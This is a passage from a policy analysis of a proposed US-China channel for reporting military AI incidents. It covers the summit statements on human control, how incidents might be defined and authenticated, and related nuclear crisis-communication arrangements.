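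Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the same week. On 20 November, back in the United States, Bessent described what they had agreed about AI and military force. Reuters quotes him in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and his wording changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

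Under the first version, which omits the word "major", a person would have to take part before A's program disabled a relay computer abroad. Under the other two, which include it, A could argue that disabling one computer was routine network defence, while B, having lost its radar data, would call it a major attack. Bessent also didn't define "involved", so the two sides could still disagree about what counts as human control.

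*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks included a promise to keep AI "always under human control". It also reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement Bessent described. As with the May announcement about North Korea, only one government has reported this agreement. Beijing has accepted human control as a general principle, but that isn't the same as accepting Bessent's rule.

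### What exists in early December 2026

| Question | What the public statements establish |
|---|---|
| Does the incident channel exist? | The two governments agreed in September to create it; neither list of results gives an opening date |
| Did the November AI exchange take place? | Not confirmed in the accounts of November's meetings |
| Have the militaries signed the memorandum? | Not confirmed; talks were reportedly still under way in mid-November |
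| Who will staff the channel? | No public answer |
| What counts as an incident? | No public definition |
| Does the channel cover military and nuclear events? | The published wording neither includes nor excludes them |
| How will the two sides authenticate messages? | No public answer |

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that doesn't prove that the promised dialogue met, since it would presumably need technical officials and its own agenda. The memorandum may be finished but not yet announced. A signing would have been an easy success for both governments to advertise, so their silence suggests that it remained unsigned. The next obvious occasion for a signing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet again.

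If A and B were the United States and China, they would have to use their existing lines for now. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a blog post with recommendations for the new channel, reports that the military telephone line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That is too slow for the timeline based on Jiang's scenario, in which B's generals were presenting options for retaliation after ten minutes, though it might be acceptable for discussing an encounter between two ships the week before.

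*Logogram* also argues that the people on existing lines lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means. This is a good reason to have engineers on call, but I doubt they should answer the line themselves. An engineer can explain what a program did, but B also needs someone who can say what A's forces are doing. A duty officer with prepared texts and an engineer's phone number could send the first message sooner than a committee of specialists.

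The choice of negotiators makes it harder to guess who would staff the line. Bessent and He Lifeng deal mainly with economic policy, and neither commands anyone who would know why a naval program had malfunctioned. If the US Treasury runs the American end, B's message would have to go from there to the Pentagon before anyone could investigate. Economic officials might still suit incidents at banks or AI companies.

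### Why the definition matters

An unclear definition would cause legal arguments and also change how much B could learn from the channel. In the earlier example, honest states reported 90% of accidents, and 50% of attackers falsely claimed one. A message therefore raised B's belief in an accident from 50% to 64%, and silence lowered it to 17%.

Now suppose A's officials often can't decide whether an event counts as an "AI incident", and so report only 45% of accidents. Of 100 accidents and 100 attacks, B receives 45 honest messages and 50 dishonest ones. B now puts the probability of an accident at 47% after a message and 52% after silence. Either way, B learns almost nothing, although the link works perfectly and every message is authentic.

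The two governments could avoid much of this problem if they defined incidents by their effects. For example, each could promise to report any automated action that disables a computer in the other country, whether or not the program used AI. An officer could then send the notice without waiting for engineers to classify the software. Each side could also report the loss of a computer on its own territory.

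Such a rule might produce far too many reports. Companies and armed forces block or disrupt foreign computers every day, and Bessent accused Chinese AI models of being used in cyberattacks while praising the Shenzhen agreement. If either side reported every such attack, the other would struggle to pick out the few reports that mattered. The governments could limit urgent notices to military systems, power grids and similar services, and discuss the rest at ordinary meetings. B would still have to decide whether to tell A that its relay belonged to one of the protected systems.

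Lonergan points out that Beijing treats AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Chinese officials might therefore want to report a foreign chatbot that spreads political criticism, but American officials would probably refuse to treat that as an incident. Limiting reports to a short list of physical and technical effects would keep that dispute out of the channel.

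Authentication should be easier to agree on than the definition. The two militaries met in Washington and Shanghai in November, and officials at either meeting could have exchanged secret keys in person. An impostor like the one who copied Marco Rubio's voice could exploit a channel built on ordinary telephones or messaging apps. Neither government has to publish its exact method, but officials on both sides should know before a crisis which terminal, key and callback procedure to expect.

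### Confidence-building without verification

An article from Brookings criticises two aims for the AI dialogue, both of which go well beyond warnings, as too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control but thinks the two governments could define redlines for cyber operations and autonomous military escalation, among other risks.

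Lonergan would judge the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures. She points out that they wouldn't restrain either country's AI industry or change which country is ahead. She also notes that China shares the concern about escalation, having warned in a 2021 official paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

A promise that nobody can verify may be worth very little, particularly between governments that distrust each other. I think promises about software have this problem, but governments can verify some other promises without inspectors, such as a promise to answer within ten minutes.

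Modest aims might also protect the channel from arguments over who is winning. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Bessent insists that American companies must keep their lead. If a warning line came with limits on AI development, opponents of the limits in Washington would have a reason to oppose the line. McGuire might answer that warnings don't reduce the underlying danger, and he would have a point, because A's program can act long before anyone sends a message. But limiting how fast a company develops its models wouldn't necessarily stop A's military from using an old program badly. The proposals by Sisson and Jiang to restrict autonomous attacks are more relevant to that problem.

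Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, is more cautious about where to start. It suggests dividing the discussion into misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects on society. It considers misuse, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, the most promising first topic. Neither government would have to admit a mistake or reveal what its own military does. For the same reason, these talks would prepare governments poorly for a message like A's to B, which begins by admitting that A's own program caused the damage.

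Unofficial talks can prepare governments for that harder subject. Xiao and colleagues describe discussions between American and Chinese experts that range from definitions to loss of control over AI systems. These talks don't bind either government, but they could produce a draft list of reportable events and show officials where English and Chinese terms differ.

### Getting into the habit

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a September 2026 article from the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking before such a crisis occurs. It notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit.

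In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue on AI risks and incidents, based partly on the maritime talks that brought officers to Shanghai in November. They think such talks last when the two countries meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical or strategic value in attending.

The maritime talks began in 1998, and their long history supports the claim that rivals can keep a dialogue going. But China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two militaries didn't resume them until 2024, so they held no maritime talks during one of the periods when a collision would have been most dangerous. Regular meetings can train people and improve procedures in calm years, but they don't guarantee that either government will keep talking during a dispute.

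The two militaries also describe the purpose of contact differently. According to the U.S. Department of War, an American official said in July 2026 that the Pentagon wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", which would include periods of bad relations. In November, China's defence ministry asked the United States to improve communication and manage differences to contribute to a stable relationship. The Chinese wording presents communication as part of good relations, which leaves room to reduce it when relations worsen.

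Beijing might find it easier to commit to a small technical duty, such as sending the text-only acknowledgements that Christian Ruhl proposed and testing the channel every day. It could still stop answering as a protest, as North Korea has, but Washington would notice within a day rather than after a strike.

We would probably learn more from the first few uses than from another summit statement. A good early test would be whether one government reports a minor, slightly embarrassing malfunction before the other finds it. A state risks very little by reporting someone else's criminals, but when it admits that its own drone strayed or that its own program reached a foreign network, it gives the other side some evidence that it will also report bad news later.

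### Russia, the five powers and the United Nations

The United States has detailed but old agreements with Russia and few current talks, while it talks often with China but has few detailed agreements there. The 1971 Accidents Agreement with Moscow doesn't mention AI, which may be an advantage because its duty to report interference with warning systems applies whatever the cause. The United States and China have no equivalent. Copying that duty would give them something more precise than a channel for "AI incidents", and they wouldn't have to define AI.

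Governments have had more success with statements about human control, although their wording varies.

| Statement | What people are supposed to control | Does it cover the warning that reaches a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Probably, since a warning informs the decision |
| US and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
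| US defence act, 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | Not clearly |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement has a decisive role in its nuclear forces | Not clearly |
| China, after the September 2026 summit | AI in general | Possibly, but with no details |
| Bessent's account of Shenzhen, 2026 | Military decisions, or only major operations | No |

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest of the nuclear statements, and one of the oldest, in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. Russia gave its own assurance at the next review conference, in 2026, so all five have now endorsed some role for people. Their wording differs, and most of it concerns the final decision.

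The word "control" is also hard to apply to a warning. An officer who reads B's screen and passes the result on is involved, but may have no independent way to question it. A more useful promise would be that any leader who receives an AI-generated attack warning will also receive the underlying sensor data and be told that a machine produced the warning. A rival couldn't verify this either, but each government would benefit from keeping the promise even if the other did not.

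States without nuclear weapons have pressed for firmer commitments. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which urged nuclear-armed states to commit themselves to human control. More than a hundred countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Both have separately promised that people will have a role in launch decisions, so their votes suggest that they prefer to write such promises themselves and don't want the General Assembly to shape their nuclear policies.

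In January 2022, the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers also jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said they would maintain measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The declaration had some value, but its promises were general and it did not set up a communication line for use in a crisis.

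The United States, Britain and France have proposed a more practical step, a crisis line for the leaders of all five states, but the five haven't agreed to it. It would add few new links, because the survey of existing lines found one for six of the ten pairs. Two of the remaining pairs are allies (the United States with France, and France with Britain), so the main additions would be lines from Beijing to London and Paris.

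A shared line could also let all five leaders receive the same text at the same time. If A's program had disabled a satellite that several countries used, A could send one explanation and each recipient would know that the others had it too, which would make it harder for A to tell them different stories. But A's leader might be less willing to admit anything to four governments than to one, and China and Russia might expect the three Western allies to prepare their answers together. A system that allowed both private and shared messages would avoid some of these problems.

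The line would still leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, so it would not help in South Asia or on the Korean peninsula, two of the places where an unexplained launch could be most dangerous.
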